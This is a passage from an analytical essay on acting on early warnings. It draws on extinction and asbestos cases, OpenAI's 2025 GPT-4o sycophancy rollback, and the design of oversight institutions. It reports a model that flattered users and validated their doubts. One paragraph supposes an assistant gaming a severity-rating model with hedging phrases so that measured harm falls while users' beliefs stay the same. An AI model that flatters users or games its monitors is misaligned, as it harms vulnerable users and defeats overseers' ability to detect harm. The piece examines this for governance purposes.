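Without such a plan, monitoring can continue until there is nothing left to monitor. *Counting the books while the library burns* (Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle, 2013) collects examples from conservation in which scientists tracked species to local or total extinction, with no intervention planned. The clearest case is the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny Australian bat. Surveys recorded its decline from the 1990s onwards, but the government did not approve an attempt at captive breeding until July 2009. By then, the team sent to catch the bats could find only one, which they failed to catch. Nobody has detected the species since August 26 of that year.

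Better data would have made little difference, because the surveys had already shown the decline, but nothing required anyone to act once it reached a certain point. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin et al., 2012) contrasts the bat with the orange-bellied parrot, also Australian. The parrot's managers already had a recovery team and a captive flock. When counts fell sharply, they soon caught wild birds to strengthen the flock, and the species survives.

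The European Environment Agency studied the same failure in public health and pollution. Its two reports, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013), cover more than 30 cases, including asbestos, leaded petrol and overfishing. A British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harmful in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The first report cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to a rare cancer was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country some 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros.

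One objection is that the agency chose these cases because the warnings had proved right, which is the selection error that Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated with collapsed populations. A Dutch minister in 1965 would have received many plausible warnings, and the estimate leaves out the cost of acting on all of them.

The agency addressed this objection in the second report with a chapter on false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged that only four were. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. This weakens the claim that regulators constantly overreact. But a warning that everyone ignored and that proved wrong would appear neither among the 88 cases nor in the agency's case studies. The case studies are therefore good evidence of how institutions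 delay, but they can't show how often an early warning is right.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

The best-documented AI case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

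Before the release, nearly all the numbers were good. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it and were more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about its flattery, but OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

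Users noticed almost at once and complained publicly. By Sunday, two days after the release, the company agreed with them. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the figures look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The last promise in effect lowered the standard of proof for acting on a concern.

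This was a fast response to a sudden fault, but the record on slow harm is much worse. OpenAI restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had, but nobody at the company was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

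People noticed the jump in April because they could compare the model with the one they had used the day before. The rollback returned them to a version that had already drifted, though less noticeably, and that version stayed in use through the spring and summer. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or which version was involved in each.

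In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Outside psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems but still poor at spotting harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users said they had lost a friend. After a wave of complaints the company brought GPT-4o back, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*, and did not permanently withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The model had become harder to withdraw because people had grown attached to it through use and resisted losing it.

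Meanwhile, the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI, including those on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

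### When people are rewarded for a quiet indicator

A thumbs-down is useful as an observation because it usually means that something went wrong. But once OpenAI trained the model to earn approval, the ratings partly measured how good the model had become at pleasing people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, under which a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

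An indicator can become less reliable in this way even when no one is dishonest. A higher adenoma detection rate predicts fewer cancers, probably because a doctor who finds many adenomas is looking carefully at the whole bowel. AI raises the rate by pointing out tiny growths already in view, so a careless doctor with AI can score as well as a careful one without it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* warns that this may break the link between the rate and cancer and leave the rate open to gaming.

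People sometimes cheat to meet a target. After the English health service told ambulance crews to reach life-threatening calls within eight minutes, inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to meet the target (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, *What's measured is what matters*, 2006).

The count of severe conversations would be vulnerable to both. If the company knew the rating model, it could train its assistant until that model no longer rated the assistant's conversations as severe. The assistant might learn to add "but I could be wrong" before endorsing a user's suspicion, and the count would fall while the user's beliefs stayed the same. A company might do this believing that it was fixing the problem.

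A regulator can slow an indicator's decay by keeping a second rating model that the company never sees, and by having people read a random sample of conversations that the first model passed. It should also keep checking the indicator against the outcome it stands for. If severe conversations halve over a year but interviews show users losing as many friends as before, the indicator has stopped working. Indicators will still fail eventually, so the regulator should expect to replace them from time to time.

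### Who should have the authority to act

The authority to act could lie with the developer, a regulator or an independent body.

| | Access to data | Incentives | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete logs, and the ability to run randomized tests | Loses users by acting, but risks lawsuits and its reputation by waiting | Days |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Answers to the public, but also faces lobbying and blame for costly mistakes | Months or years |
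| Independent body | Whatever a law or contract grants | No share in sales, but may depend on whoever pays it | Weeks, often with power only to recommend |

The developer is indispensable because it controls the data, and no outsider could have restored an old version of ChatGPT in a day. But the company had a conflict of interest, because it was judging the harm while trying to increase use. The attorneys general have no such conflict, but their demand for records came more than a year after the rollback.

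Williams and Scurrell argue that developers can't close this gap by evaluating themselves, and point to aviation, medicines and financial auditing, where outsiders check the work. Medicine also offers a warning. They cite a finding that only 9 percent of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release. Auditing is a weaker precedent than it looks, because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts for years while earning large fees from the company.

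A closer model may be the data monitoring committee of a drug trial. Its members are independent of the manufacturer, see results that the manufacturer doesn't, and apply stopping rules written before the trial began. The committee normally only makes recommendations, but they are difficult to ignore. A drug trial also has a control group and an end date, which a committee for AI would lack unless someone arranged them.

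Dividing the authority among an independent body, the developer and the regulator would probably work better than giving all of it to one of them. The independent body, with a legal right to the data, could decide whether an alarm is real and which step of the response plan applies. The developer would carry out the first steps within days, because only it can. The regulator could order a halt and would settle appeals. If the developer disagreed, it could publish its reasons, but the response agreed in advance would go ahead while the regulator considered them.
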